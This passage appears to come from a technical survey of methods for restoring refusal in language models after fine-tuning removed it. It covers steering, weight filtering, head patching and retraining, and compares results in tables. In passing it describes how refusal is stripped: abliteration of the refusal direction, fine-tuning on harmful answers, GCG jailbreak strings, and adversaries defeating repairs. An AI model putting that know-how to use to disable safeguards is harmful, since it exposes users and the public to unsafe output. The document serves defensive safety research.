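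To restore the direction, engineers compute r̂ from the aligned checkpoint and choose a strength. They can then add the direction to the hidden state while the model runs,

h′ = h + c r̂,

or edit the matrices that write into the residual stream,

W′ = W + λ r̂ r̂ᵀW.

The first version adds the same amount for every prompt. The second multiplies the component of the matrix's output along r̂ by 1 + λ, so setting λ = −1 gives the abliteration edit described earlier.

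For example, suppose a matrix writes 3 along r̂ on harmful prompts and −1 on harmless ones. Adding c = 2 changes these values to 5 and 1, which moves the harmless prompts toward refusal as well. Editing the matrix with λ = 0.5 changes them to 4.5 and −1.5, which widens the gap between harmful and harmless prompts. But if fine-tuning has lowered the value on harmful prompts to −0.5, the same edit lowers it further, to −0.75. So engineers should check the sign of these values, which takes only a few forward passes, before they edit the weights.

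### The whole state and its largest direction

Lee and colleagues tested directly how much of a full-state patch a single direction can replace. They ran the aligned and the damaged checkpoint on 40 AdvBench prompts and collected the differences δ = h_A − h_D at one layer in a matrix. The first singular vector of that matrix, u₁, is the direction that accounts for most of the squared difference. They then compared three lockstep patches:

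- the full state, h_D + δ
- the part along u₁, h_D + u₁u₁ᵀδ
- the remainder, h_D + δ − u₁u₁ᵀδ

The table gives the refusal rate after each patch. The last column divides the second rate by the first.

| Damaged checkpoint | Layer | Full state | Part along u₁ | Remainder | Share kept by u₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all matrices, five passes | 18 of 32 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
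| Same | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, attention only, three passes | 22 of 32 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Same | 26 of 32 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 17 of 40 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Same | 22 of 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

In OLMo-2-13B, one direction accounted for nearly all the restored refusal, and the rest of the state restored almost none. In the attention-only Llama checkpoint, neither the direction nor the rest of the state worked alone, but together they restored at least 0.93. The damaged upper layers evidently needed both, as in the three-component circuit, which needs two inputs present. In the other Llama checkpoint, the remainder at layer 26 restored 0.68 without the largest direction, so that direction had little to do with refusal there.

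A single direction might still be enough for Llama and Yi, despite their low values. u₁ is the direction in which the checkpoints differ most, not the one that affects refusal most. After training on harmful answers, much of that difference could concern the wording of the answer. However, Lee and colleagues scored u₁ on the same 40 prompts they computed it from, which should have favoured it. The table also covers only four training runs, so the contrast between OLMo and the other two models could partly reflect differences between runs.

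### Adding the refusal direction while the model runs

The part along u₁ still comes from the aligned model and differs in amount for each prompt. A fixed vector would be much easier to use, so Lee and colleagues also added the aligned checkpoint's refusal direction to the damaged checkpoint. They tried several bands of neighbouring layers, four strengths and two rules for writing the direction into the state.

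In Llama, the best of these combinations reached a refusal rate of 0.37, compared with 0.92 in the aligned checkpoint. Because 0.37 is the best result of a search, it is more likely to be too high than too low. The result is consistent with Kabir and Tiganj's finding that directional patches hardly restored refusal after supervised training on harmful answers.

In Qwen2.5-14B, one combination reached 0.98, almost the aligned checkpoint's 0.99. But this repair, mentioned at the start, also refused 66% of harmless prompts, while the aligned checkpoint refused none of them. The direction can produce refusals in this model, but in this form it couldn't restore the distinction between requests to refuse and requests to answer. This is likely because the added vector moves harmless prompts along with harmful ones, so a strength that pushes nearly every harmful prompt over the threshold also pushes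 many harmless ones over it.

Llama is the only model with published results for both experiments, so it is unknown whether a fixed vector would work in OLMo-2-13B, where the per-prompt version did so well.

Strong steering can also produce text that only looks like a refusal. Text that endlessly repeats "I cannot" matches the refusal pattern and passes a perplexity check because it is highly predictable. Of 28,417 answers that Lee and colleagues had counted as coherent refusals, 1,273 were degenerate, and 90% of those came from a control in their steering experiments. A check for repeated phrases would remove such answers before anyone compares repairs.

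### Why a successful transplant is not yet a repair

The full-state patch restores the most refusal, but it requires running the aligned model alongside the damaged one, which roughly doubles the compute for every answer. A team with enough compute for this might do better to let the aligned model answer any request that a filter flags.

When a patch covers every position, engineers can use an equivalent hybrid model instead of running a second model. For example, if patching at layer 18 restores refusal, they can reset layers 0 to 18 to their aligned weights. After a LoRA fine-tune, they only need to delete the adapter from those layers.

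The hybrid loses whatever the reset layers learned during fine-tuning. In the six checkpoints of Lee and colleagues, the recovery depth after 100 harmful examples was between about half and four fifths of the network, so a repair at that depth would undo most of the fine-tune. Their models were fine-tuned only on harmful examples and had no useful new skill to lose. A company that trained its model on medical records would have to measure how much of the model's skill at its task survives. If very little does, using the aligned model is simpler.

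No fixed set of weights in the damaged model can exactly reproduce a patch that changes only part of a state, because the amount the patch adds depends on the difference between two running models. Such a patch tests what the damaged state lacks, but engineers still have to find a repair that supplies it.

### Restoring seventeen attention heads

Copying fewer parts should leave more of the fine-tune intact. A small exploratory experiment used patching to look for a small set of parts to copy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after a LoRA fine-tune on bad medical advice. The model's problem was unsafe answers to ordinary health questions rather than lost refusal, but the method would be the same for lost refusal.

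The search covered 784 attention heads and 224 blocks of 2,368 MLP neurons each, for a total of 1,008 units. It started with the 200 units that the adapter had changed most and patched them one at a time from the original model. It kept those that clearly shifted multiple-choice medical answers toward the safe option and checked them on general science questions. It then added the remaining units one by one, keeping each only if it improved the set without lowering the science score too far. The search ended with 17 attention heads in layers 12 to 19 and no MLP blocks.

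A judge model then rated written answers to 36 new questions without knowing which method had produced them.

| Method | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Patching 17 heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Three safe example answers in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Removing a single direction | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Instruction to be safe | 10 | 3 | 23 |

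Restoring the heads worked far better than restoring the single direction, which here was the average difference between the two models' states on medical prompts. Few-shot prompting, which puts example answers in the prompt and needs no access to the model's internals, came closest to the heads. With 36 questions, 27 safe answers are not reliably better than 23, but the difference between one and nine unsafe answers is harder to attribute to chance and matters more for medical advice.

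Restoring the 17 heads may work partly by making correct answers more likely in general, not just safe ones. It raised the margin for safe medical answers by 8.0 logits, compared with 1.5 for restoring 17 random units. But it also raised the margin for correct science answers by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units.

The experiment's first filter, which selected units by how much the adapter had changed them, was close to useless. The rank correlation between that change and how much patching the unit changed behaviour was −0.167. Some of the 808 discarded units might therefore have worked better than the 17 heads. Patching all 1,008 units separately would have required only about five times as many runs at that stage.

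A similar search in Llama-3.1-8B found 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model. The first attempt stopped at five units and barely helped because the limit on changes to the science score, which suited Qwen, was too strict for Llama. Each model had only one training run, so these results are a reason to try the method on lost refusal but not evidence that it works there.

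Even finding the perfect set of heads to patch would not give the team new weights to install. The adapter in these fine-tunes was on the MLPs, so the heads' weights should be identical in the two models. The heads' outputs differed because the MLPs had changed their inputs. As in the layer 3 example, the patch works only while the original model runs and supplies the outputs.

### Choosing parts by similarity

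Some methods repair weights without patching, choosing which parts to repair by how far fine-tuning has moved them. SafeMERGE, by Djuhera and colleagues, scores each layer of a fine-tuned model and merges those that have moved too far with the matching layers of a safer model. NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment) builds a reference model with strengthened safety, finds the neurons that matter most for safety, and replaces those that fine-tuning has made too different from the reference.

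SafeMERGE's score measures how closely the fine-tuning update follows the alignment update. Let D be the change in one matrix and C an operator that keeps mainly the part of D along the alignment directions. The score is the cosine similarity

s = ⟨D, CD⟩ / (‖D‖ ‖CD‖),

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A score below a threshold τ marks the change for repair. Computing it takes only weights, so it is much less work than a component sweep.

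Lee and colleagues used the same kind of score to select matrices in Llama-3.1-8B. They replaced each selected matrix's update D with its filtered version CD, rather than merging the matrix with a safer one. They filtered every matrix at τ = 1, which is the experiment described earlier, and only the lowest-scoring matrices at lower thresholds.

| Threshold | Refusal, all matrices trained for five passes | Refusal, attention trained for three passes |
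|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.52–0.80 | 0.06–0.12 |
| 1.0 | 0.88–0.96 | 0.80–0.94 |

Filtering only the most suspicious matrices did not fully restore refusal, which returned completely only when every matrix was filtered. A lower threshold filters fewer matrices and so leaves more of the update in place, which means this isn't a fair test of the ranking. A fair test would compare the top-ranked matrices with randomly selected ones, filtering an equally large share of the update in each case.

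Patching may be a better way to choose layers than similarity, because it measures the effect on behaviour and not just how much a layer changed. In the medical experiment, the amount of change was a poor guide to that effect. However, patching may restore refusal at a later layer than the one whose weights caused the damage.

The more direct test for a weight repair is to copy one layer's weights from the aligned checkpoint and see whether the model refuses. Only one model has to run, so testing all 32 layers of the example model on 40 prompts takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, half as many as a lockstep sweep. Engineers could then restore the best few layers together and compare the result with restoring the same number of layers chosen by similarity and at random. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for lost refusal, so the claim that patching would improve SafeMERGE or NLSR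 remains untested.

### Amplifying the direction in the weights

Han and Takahashi propose a repair that doesn't require ranking layers. Their Safety Direction Adapter changes the attention and MLP matrices that write into the residual stream to W′ = W + λ v vᵀW, with a separate direction v for each layer. They compute these directions from the aligned model, at the last token before its answer. In the smaller models λ is 0.2, which increases each matrix's output along v by 20%.

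The edit is a rank-1 LoRA adapter, so a team can load or remove it without changing the original file. The same adapter works for every fine-tune of one aligned model. For models with 1 to 2 billion weights, computing the directions takes one or two minutes on a V100, an older data-centre GPU.

They tested the adapter on the 20 public checkpoints described earlier. The table shows average scores for the fine-tunes in each family. Higher scores mean safer answers to harmful requests or more answers to harmless ones.

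| Family | Safety: aligned | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Harmless requests: aligned | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.3 | 27.4 | 30.0 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.0 | 64.7 | 68.2 | 46.4 | 26.3 | 24.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.6 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 31.3 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 55.0 | 52.7 | 58.3 | 44.6 | 41.1 | 33.5 |

Safety rose in all four families and ended above the aligned model's score. In two of them, though, fine-tuning had not reduced safety on average, so the adapter added refusals rather than restoring them. The repaired models also answered fewer harmless requests in every family, by up to 7.6 points. When Han and Takahashi used a single judge instead of the majority of three, a gain in safety could become a loss.

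The averages combine very different results from individual checkpoints. Aegis-SFT-DPO, whose refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.18 with the aligned model's, gained 6.5 points on the average of all four scores. Sushi-Coder had a cosine of 0.97 and a clear safety loss, but gained only 0.1. Three other Llama fine-tunes got worse overall. So the cosine does not predict which checkpoints the adapter will help.

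The results also depend on how engineers compute the direction and how widely they apply it. When Han and Takahashi used one direction in all layers of the Qwen3-1.7B fine-tunes, with λ at 1, resistance to cyber misuse rose by 26.8 points, but the score for harmless requests fell from 26.3 to 4.6. In a separate test, they replaced the harmless prompts used to compute the direction with everyday Alpaca instructions. For one Llama fine-tune, this turned a loss of 4.8 points on harmless requests into a gain of 1.2.

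They also compared the adapter with RESTA, which changes all the weights by taking the difference between an aligned model and a deliberately unaligned copy and adding half of it to the fine-tuned model. On the eight Llama-3.2-1B checkpoints, both repairs raised the four-score average by 2.3 points. The adapter improved safety more (8.5 points against 5.9), while RESTA slightly improved the answers to harmless requests. Editing one direction per layer therefore did about as well on average as changing every weight, though neither repair was based on a search for the damaged parts.

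### Putting the aligned direction where the fine-tuned model uses it

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines the refusal direction with a simple form of localisation. Its method, SPECTRA, first searches each checkpoint for the direction that best stops refusal when removed and causes refusal when added. Fine-tuning can change the layer where SPECTRA finds this direction. In Gemma-2-9B, the layer changed from 31 to 21 after medical training but stayed at 31 after financial training. SPECTRA then takes the direction from the aligned model and puts it into the layer found in the fine-tuned one.

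The edit also includes a gate that is meant to spare harmless requests. Chhabra and colleagues run harmful prompts through the fine-tuned model and find the main output directions of the matrix W on them. If the columns of U are these directions, Π = UUᵀ keeps the part of an output that lies among them. The new weights are

W′ = W + α r₁r₁ᵀΠW,

where r₁ is the aligned model's direction. For an output h, the edit adds α(r₁ᵀΠh) r₁, so its strength depends on the prompt.

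They argue that harmless prompts mostly fall outside the gate and so would be nearly unchanged. The formula alone doesn't guarantee this, because in two of the three Llama-2 models U spans 2,096 of 4,096 dimensions, and a random vector would have about half its squared length in a subspace that large. At the last prompt token, they measured a much stronger gate response along r₁ to harmful prompts than to harmless ones, but five tokens from the end of the prompt the two responses were nearly the same.

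To choose the direction and the layer, they tested a simpler version without the gate on a medical fine-tune of Llama-2-7B-Chat. They attacked the model with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. Without a repair, the attack succeeded 31% of the time.

| Direction | At layer 13, found in the fine-tuned model | At layer 14, found in the aligned model |
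|---|---|---|
| From the aligned model | 4% | 20% |
| From the fine-tuned model | 25% | 27% |
| Difference between the two | 4% | 18% |

The choice of layer mattered as much as the choice of direction. But this result comes from one model and the layers are neighbours, so chance in the attack's search could explain part of the 16-point difference between them. A random direction at layer 13 would have been a useful control.

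SPECTRA lowered most attack success rates when it used the gate and a strength tuned separately for each model. The table gives the percentages before and after the repair.

| Fine-tuned model | Plain harmful requests | GCG | Harmful requests in the model's own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 0 → 0 | 31 → 6 | 28.8 → 11.6 |
| Llama-2, law | 0 → 0 | 66 → 43 | 17.0 → 6.5 |
| Llama-2, finance | 0 → 0 | 62 → 47 | 8.5 → 7.1 |
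| Gemma-2, medical | 1 → 0 | 36 → 0 | 20.0 → 5.4 |
| Gemma-2, finance | 21 → 0 | 66 → 1 | 71.8 → 7.0 |

Only the financial Gemma model had clearly stopped refusing plain requests. The Llama models still refused all of them, so the repair mainly made them harder to jailbreak and safer on specialised questions. The comparison doesn't measure how much of this resistance fine-tuning had removed, because it leaves out the aligned models. It includes the fine-tuned tasks, unlike the tests of the Safety Direction Adapter. Scores on medical questions didn't change, and those on law and finance rose or fell by at most 3.3 points.

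Chhabra and colleagues also looked for the source of the damage in the medical Llama model. At layer 13, the attention and MLP outputs had lost about a quarter of their strength along the refusal direction. Almost all of this loss came from weaker input from the layers below, not from layer 13's own weights. Copying that layer's aligned weights back would therefore have repaired very little, even though adding the direction there worked. The 17-head repair showed the same difference between restoring activations and restoring weights, but here a weight edit could make up for the missing signal without a second model.

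On 1,000 Alpaca instructions, SPECTRA changed the rate of false refusals by 0.2 points on average, while SafeMERGE raised it by 15 points and simply adding the refusal direction raised it by 94. These figures don't show which repair is best, because the comparison gives no attack success rates for the other methods. A method that makes a model refuse nearly everything when applied too strongly can still be useful at a lower strength. Alpaca instructions are also an easy test of over-refusal, since few of them sound harmful.

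### Checking the requests next to the repaired ones

In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test. They collected 400 harmful requests that eight ordinary chat models had answered, 50 per model, and generated 29 similar prompts for each request. Nineteen keep the harmful intent but change the wording, language, punctuation or spelling. Five keep the structure of the request but ask for something harmless, and five use its alarming words in a harmless question.

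This gives two scores for each repair. The first is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, out of the original and its 19 variants. The second is the share of the ten harmless neighbours it answers. A model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. If a repair works only on the exact wording of a request, the model still answers the harmless neighbours but fails to refuse the paraphrases.

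Canesse and colleagues tested four steering methods, including three that adjust the steering strength to the prompt. They found that a method could correct most harmful variants and still cause the model to refuse many similar but harmless requests, even when its MMLU score hardly changed. Tests of general ability therefore can't replace tests on these harmless requests.

The methods add or scale directions rather than copy states from another checkpoint, although the paper's title uses the term "activation patching". The models also had not lost safety through fine-tuning. The results are therefore a warning about steering and don't show whether restoring heads or layers causes less collateral damage.

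The test would suit that comparison. Engineers could start from 50 requests that the aligned checkpoint refuses and the damaged one answers, generate the neighbours, and run both checkpoints on them first. The aligned checkpoint will refuse some harmless neighbours, and a repaired model shouldn't lose points for refusing those too. For the 8-billion-weight example, answering all 1,500 prompts takes about 5.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per repaired model, roughly four times as many as the behavioural test.

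The repairs have to be compared at equal strength. Engineers can adjust each one until the model refuses the same share of harmful variants, say 90%, and then compare how many harmless neighbours the model still answers and how well it performs the fine-tuned task. If a direction edit matches a set of restored heads on both measures, searching for the heads has not produced a better repair.

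## Repairs that need no location

Searching for specific layers or heads to restore is worthwhile only if restoring them works better than repairs that treat the whole model alike. Engineers can retrain a damaged checkpoint on a few example refusals, or edit the weight change in every matrix by the same rule. These repairs don't require knowing where refusal failed, and most take minutes or less.

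### Retraining on ten refusals

Guo and colleagues repaired their damaged checkpoints by fine-tuning them again on harmful requests paired with refusals. After damage from 100 harmless examples, 10 refusals brought attack success back to 0% in both the Llama and Qwen versions. After damage from 5,000 examples, 50 refusals were enough.

For the 8-billion-weight example, five passes over 10 refusals of 100 tokens each take 2.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, fewer than lockstep patching at a single layer and about one fortieth of the full layer sweep. With 50 refusals, the repair takes 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations, still fewer than the behavioural test.

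The repaired models had already had extra safety training on 256 or 10,000 refusals before the damage, so they may relearn refusal faster than a chat model in its released form. Guo and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, and a model that has just trained on only refusals could turn down harmless requests too. A team that uses this repair should include harmless requests with helpful answers in the training data, then test the model on both harmful and harmless requests.

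The next table shows what happened to general ability in the models damaged by full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. BoolQ tests models with yes-or-no questions about short texts.

| Model and extra safety training | MMLU: before damage | Damaged | Repaired | BoolQ: before damage | Damaged | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 256 refusals | 66.5% | 30.6% | 32.7% | 85.5% | 64.6% | 68.1% |
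| Llama, 10,000 refusals | 63.1% | 27.6% | 28.1% | 84.7% | 66.5% | 55.8% |
| Qwen, 256 refusals | 74.0% | 49.3% | 53.6% | 85.4% | 80.2% | 81.0% |
| Qwen, 10,000 refusals | 73.7% | 48.5% | 50.7% | 85.6% | 78.6% | 65.5% |

The repair restored refusal but not most of the lost ability. The repaired Llama models refuse harmful requests but still score little better than guessing on MMLU, so a team would do better to repeat the fine-tune with gentler settings than to release them. In the two models with 10,000 refusals, the repair also lowered BoolQ scores by another 11 to 13 points. After LoRA fine-tunes of the same size, the repair lowered no score by more than 0.7 points.

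Guo and colleagues take the quick recovery as a sign that fine-tuning left the model's representation of harm intact. That may be true, but a base model without safety training might learn to refuse just as quickly. Training such a model on the same 10 examples would show how much of the speed comes from safety training that survived fine-tuning.

### Starting the answer with an apology

An even simpler intervention changes no weights. Guo and colleagues made the damaged Llama models begin every answer with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry". When fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had caused the damage, this lowered attack success from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000 extra refusals, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256.

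They argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so the model must still have had that knowledge. However, text that follows an apology is usually a refusal whatever the request was, so a model can continue the pattern without recognising any harm. Starting answers to harmless requests with the same phrase would test which explanation is right. If the model also declined to give a cake recipe, the phrase alone would account for the refusals.

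For the same reason, a company couldn't repair the model by applying the prefix to all its traffic. It would need a filter to decide which requests get the apology, and with that filter, it could send a standard refusal without running the model. The prefix is more useful as a test, like the forced refusals described earlier. A large drop in attack success suggests that the damage mainly affects how answers begin.

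### Deleting the largest directions of the update

Instead of training again, engineers can remove part of the weight change. Lee and colleagues decomposed the update to each matrix into its singular directions, as described earlier, and deleted the k largest. The repaired matrix is

W′ = W_A + Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ, for i > k,

where W_A is the aligned matrix. The repair uses no prompts.

They tested it on four checkpoints after attention-only LoRA training on 5 to 100 harmful examples, with three passes over the data. The table gives the range of refusal rates across all training runs that had removed refusal.

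| Directions deleted | Llama-3.1-8B | Tulu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two at random | 0.00–0.14 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.26 | 0.00–0.26 |
| The largest | 0.04–0.98 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.88–1.00 |
| The two largest | 0.76–1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The four largest | 0.94–0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The repair also worked on other benchmarks. Averaged over 12 runs on three of the models, deleting two directions raised the refusal rate on HarmBench from almost zero to 81%, compared with 88% for the aligned checkpoints. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, the repaired models refused 0.8% of prompts and the aligned ones 3.5%, so over-refusal did not increase.

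The random deletions are a weak control because they remove much less of the update. In Llama after 100 harmful examples, the two largest directions held about 69% of the squared norm, while two random directions out of 16 hold an eighth on average. Another experiment by Lee and colleagues provides a better comparison. Deleting the two largest directions leaves about 56% of the update's norm and restored nearly all of Llama's refusal, whereas shrinking the same kind of update evenly to 8–17% of its norm restored only 0.28 to 0.70 of that refusal. Deleting those directions evidently did more than make the update smaller.

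Ordinary changes to the training weaken the repair. With 100 harmful examples, deleting two directions restored 99% of Llama's original refusal after attention-only training, 74% when the adapter covered all seven matrices in each layer, and 35% when that training ran for eight passes instead of three. Judging by the published norms, the deletion may leave too much of the update in place. After eight passes, the remaining part has a norm of about 0.44 per matrix, while the entire update after one pass has a norm of 0.20 and had already removed refusal. Deleting more directions may help, but the spectrum can't be used to tell how many are needed, and it didn't predict the failed repairs. An adversary who knows about the repair in advance can also defeat it.

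How much a repair harms performance on the fine-tuned task depends on the metric. Lee and colleagues trained nine adapters on mixtures in which 5% to 35% of the examples were harmful and the rest taught a useful task. They deleted the smallest number of directions that restored at least 80% of the original refusal. The repaired models kept 98% of what they had learned when measured by the probability they assigned to reference answers, but only 28% when measured by how closely their own written answers resembled the references. Users see the written answers, so a team should measure those before concluding that the repair did no harm to the task.

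### Filtering the update through the alignment directions

Safe LoRA, a method by Hsu and colleagues, uses the original alignment training as a guide to which parts of the update to keep. Let V be the alignment update of one matrix, as defined earlier, and let σ₁ be its largest singular value. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the update D becomes CD, with

C = VVᵀ / σ₁².

C leaves the update unchanged along the main alignment direction. It keeps a quarter of the update along a direction whose singular value is half as large, and 1% along one whose singular value is a tenth as large. For example, an update with a component of 3 along the main direction and 4 along the weakest of these directions has a norm of 5. Filtering changes it to (3, 0.04), which has a norm of about 3.

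Filtering always shrinks the update, and a smaller update does less damage whatever its direction. The matched control therefore scales the whole update down to the filtered update's norm, which turns (3, 4) into (1.8, 2.4). In the earlier comparison, filtering reached 0.88 to 0.96, and shrinking to the same norm reached 0.48 to 0.78. More than half of the recovery could therefore come from shrinking alone rather than from the alignment directions, and shrinking needs neither a base model nor a decomposition.

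Both repairs left at most 17% of the update's norm. Removing that much does no damage when the entire fine-tune was harmful, as it was here, but it might erase much of a useful fine-tune. Seth and colleagues found, in a separate test on a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on mathematics, that Safe LoRA raised refusal without lowering the mathematics score.

### Keeping the largest directions instead

Abro and Tahir propose a repair called DG-Hard, which keeps the largest directions and deletes the rest. They assume that the large directions carry the new task, while the many small ones are noise that accumulates during small-batch training. No term in the training loss removes that noise, and it can disturb other abilities, including refusal.

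Random matrix theory supplies the cut-off. If a matrix contains only independent random noise, its singular values fall within a predictable band, and their median reveals how strong the noise is. The method estimates the noise from the median singular value of the update and deletes every direction below a threshold. For a square matrix, the threshold is

τ ≈ 2.858 × median(σ).

In one MLP matrix of Llama-3.2-3B, 30 of 3,072 singular values exceeded the threshold.

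For example, the update to a square matrix might have singular values of 10 and 8 and hundreds of others close to 1. DG-Hard would set the threshold at about 2.9 and keep only the two largest directions, while the other repair would delete those two and keep the rest.

Abro and Tahir tested the safety of six full fine-tunes on harmless data: Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to), WikiQA (ranking answers) and MedQA (medical questions). The table shows refusal of harmful requests on HarmBench and over-refusal on XSTest.

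| Model and task | HarmBench: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Over-refusal: original | Fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, Winogrande | 88.0% | 75.5% | 84.0% | 8.0% | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, WikiQA | 87.5% | 84.5% | 87.5% | 7.6% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MedQA | 87.5% | 79.0% | 84.0% | 7.6% | 4.0% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Winogrande | 96.0% | 81.0% | 94.5% | 2.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
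| Qwen3.5-4B, WikiQA | 97.0% | 100.0% | 97.0% | 2.8% | 15.6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, MedQA | 95.0% | 99.5% | 91.5% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

In the four checkpoints where fine-tuning had reduced refusal, the repair recovered 59% to 100% of the loss. The Qwen model trained on WikiQA had begun to refuse too much, and the repair corrected that too. These are mild cases, since no fine-tune lowered refusal below 75%. The original Qwen model scored 95%, 96% and 97% in three measurements, so differences of a point or two are not meaningful.

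The safety test has no shrinkage control, so it can't show whether the choice of directions mattered for refusal. The tests of general ability include one, WiSE-FT, which shrinks the whole update by a constant factor. Over 14 fine-tunes, DG-Hard recovered 81% of the performance lost on benchmarks where fine-tuning had lowered scores, and WiSE-FT recovered 76%. The difference was larger on benchmarks that fine-tuning had happened to improve, where DG-Hard kept 73% of the gain and WiSE-FT kept 56%. Both kept about 97% of the score on the fine-tuned task.

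The choice between these opposite repairs probably depends on the kind of damage. Training on harmful answers teaches the model to comply with harmful requests, so the largest directions of the update carry that compliance, and deleting them helps. If the training data is harmless, those directions carry a useful task instead, and the loss of refusal may come from the rest of the update. This explanation is an inference, because neither study tested the other's repair. The experiments also differ in how much refusal the models had lost and in whether the training used LoRA.

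DG-Hard does nothing to a LoRA fine-tune, apart from rounding errors in the saved weights. A rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16 nonzero singular values and 4,080 zeros, so the median is zero. DG-Hard's threshold is then also zero, and it keeps the entire update. Abro and Tahir applied it only to full fine-tunes, whose updates do have small nonzero singular values.

A team unsure which of these edits to use can try several and test the results. In the earlier example, scoring one repaired checkpoint on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, so testing a dozen candidates would take no more compute than one full layer sweep.

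### Families of repair on the same checkpoints

Most of these results come from researchers who damaged their own models and scored their own repairs. Seth and colleagues compared different families of repair on the same fine-tunes, with the same seven refusal benchmarks. The table covers three of them:

- Task arithmetic adds a multiple of a "safety vector" to the damaged weights. The vector is the weight change produced by giving the original chat model further training on human preferences.
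- SafeGrad repeats the fine-tune from the original model and removes the parts of each gradient that conflict with safety.
- NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains the damaged model to make harmful answers less likely.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Original | Damaged | Task arithmetic | SafeGrad | NPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
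| Llama-3.1-8B, law | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, programming | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, programming | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

Task arithmetic recovered at least 84% of the lost refusal in seconds, although the model that supplies the safety vector has to be trained first. The other two methods reached higher refusal rates on the three badly damaged models but needed much more training. Each result comes from a single run, and Seth and colleagues don't treat the results as a general ranking.

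Nine of the 12 repaired models refused more harmful requests than the original did. They may be safer than the original, or they may refuse indiscriminately. The library scores over-refusal separately, but this comparison includes only refusal of harmful requests, so it doesn't show which repairs were excessive.

The repairs varied widely in their effect on ability. Constrained retraining raised task scores over the damaged checkpoints by 8.9 points on the mathematics model and 10.1 points on the law model. SCRUB, a weight repair with no term to protect ability, reduced accuracy on school mathematics to zero.

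A medical fine-tune of Llama-3.2-3B allows a comparison with SafeMERGE, the repair described earlier that chooses layers by how far their updates depart from the alignment directions. Seth and colleagues tuned the strength of each method separately. MedMCQA is a multiple-choice test of medical knowledge.

| Checkpoint | HarmBench refusal | AdvBench refusal | MedMCQA | Repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
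| Original | 87.0% | 96.0% | 52.5% | – |
| Fine-tuned | 57.5% | 81.5% | 50.6% | – |
| Task arithmetic | 72.0% | 86.5% | 50.0% | 2.9 s |
| RESTA | 60.0% | 76.5% | 46.5% | 16.6 s |
| SafeMERGE | 72.0% | 92.0% | 53.1% | 4.3 s |

Choosing layers improved on task arithmetic by 5.5 points on AdvBench and 3.1 on MedMCQA, but did not improve on it on HarmBench. SafeMERGE chooses layers from the weights in seconds, so a choice based on patching would have to beat SafeMERGE's results, not just those of task arithmetic. The strength of the repair mattered far more than the method. When task arithmetic was applied at full strength instead of one fifth, the model refused 13.5% of harmful requests and scored 20.7% on MedMCQA, below the 25% expected from guessing.

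General repairs can also miss a specialised harm. In the credit model described earlier, weight repair followed by steering raised refusal of generic harmful requests to 97.5%, higher than in the original model. But 83.3% of its answers on loans still justified decisions by attributes such as sex or religion, compared with 66.7% in the original. The diagnosis had pointed mainly to the later layers, yet strong steering there badly damaged the model's usefulness, and a gentler intervention in the early layers worked better. The two interventions differed in strength as well as in layers, so this doesn't prove that the diagnosis was wrong. An easier next step would be to retrain the model on a few correct answers to loan questions, which doesn't require diagnosing layers.

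## Whether the located layers are the ones to protect

A team that can repair its model without locating the damage might still want to know where it occurred, to prevent it in the next fine-tune. Suppose copying in the aligned state at layer 15 restores refusal. The later layers can still refuse, so the loss must depend on changes in layers 0 to 15. If engineers freeze those layers so that training can't change them, refusal should survive. Lee and colleagues tested this reasoning by freezing the layers located by patching and repeating the harmful training.

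### Freezing up to the recovery depth

In each of their six aligned checkpoints, they froze every layer from the bottom up to the recovery depth and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples. The checkpoints had refused at least 91% of harmful requests before this training, and all six refused at most 4% after it. As a control, they froze the same number of top layers instead, which also left almost no refusal.

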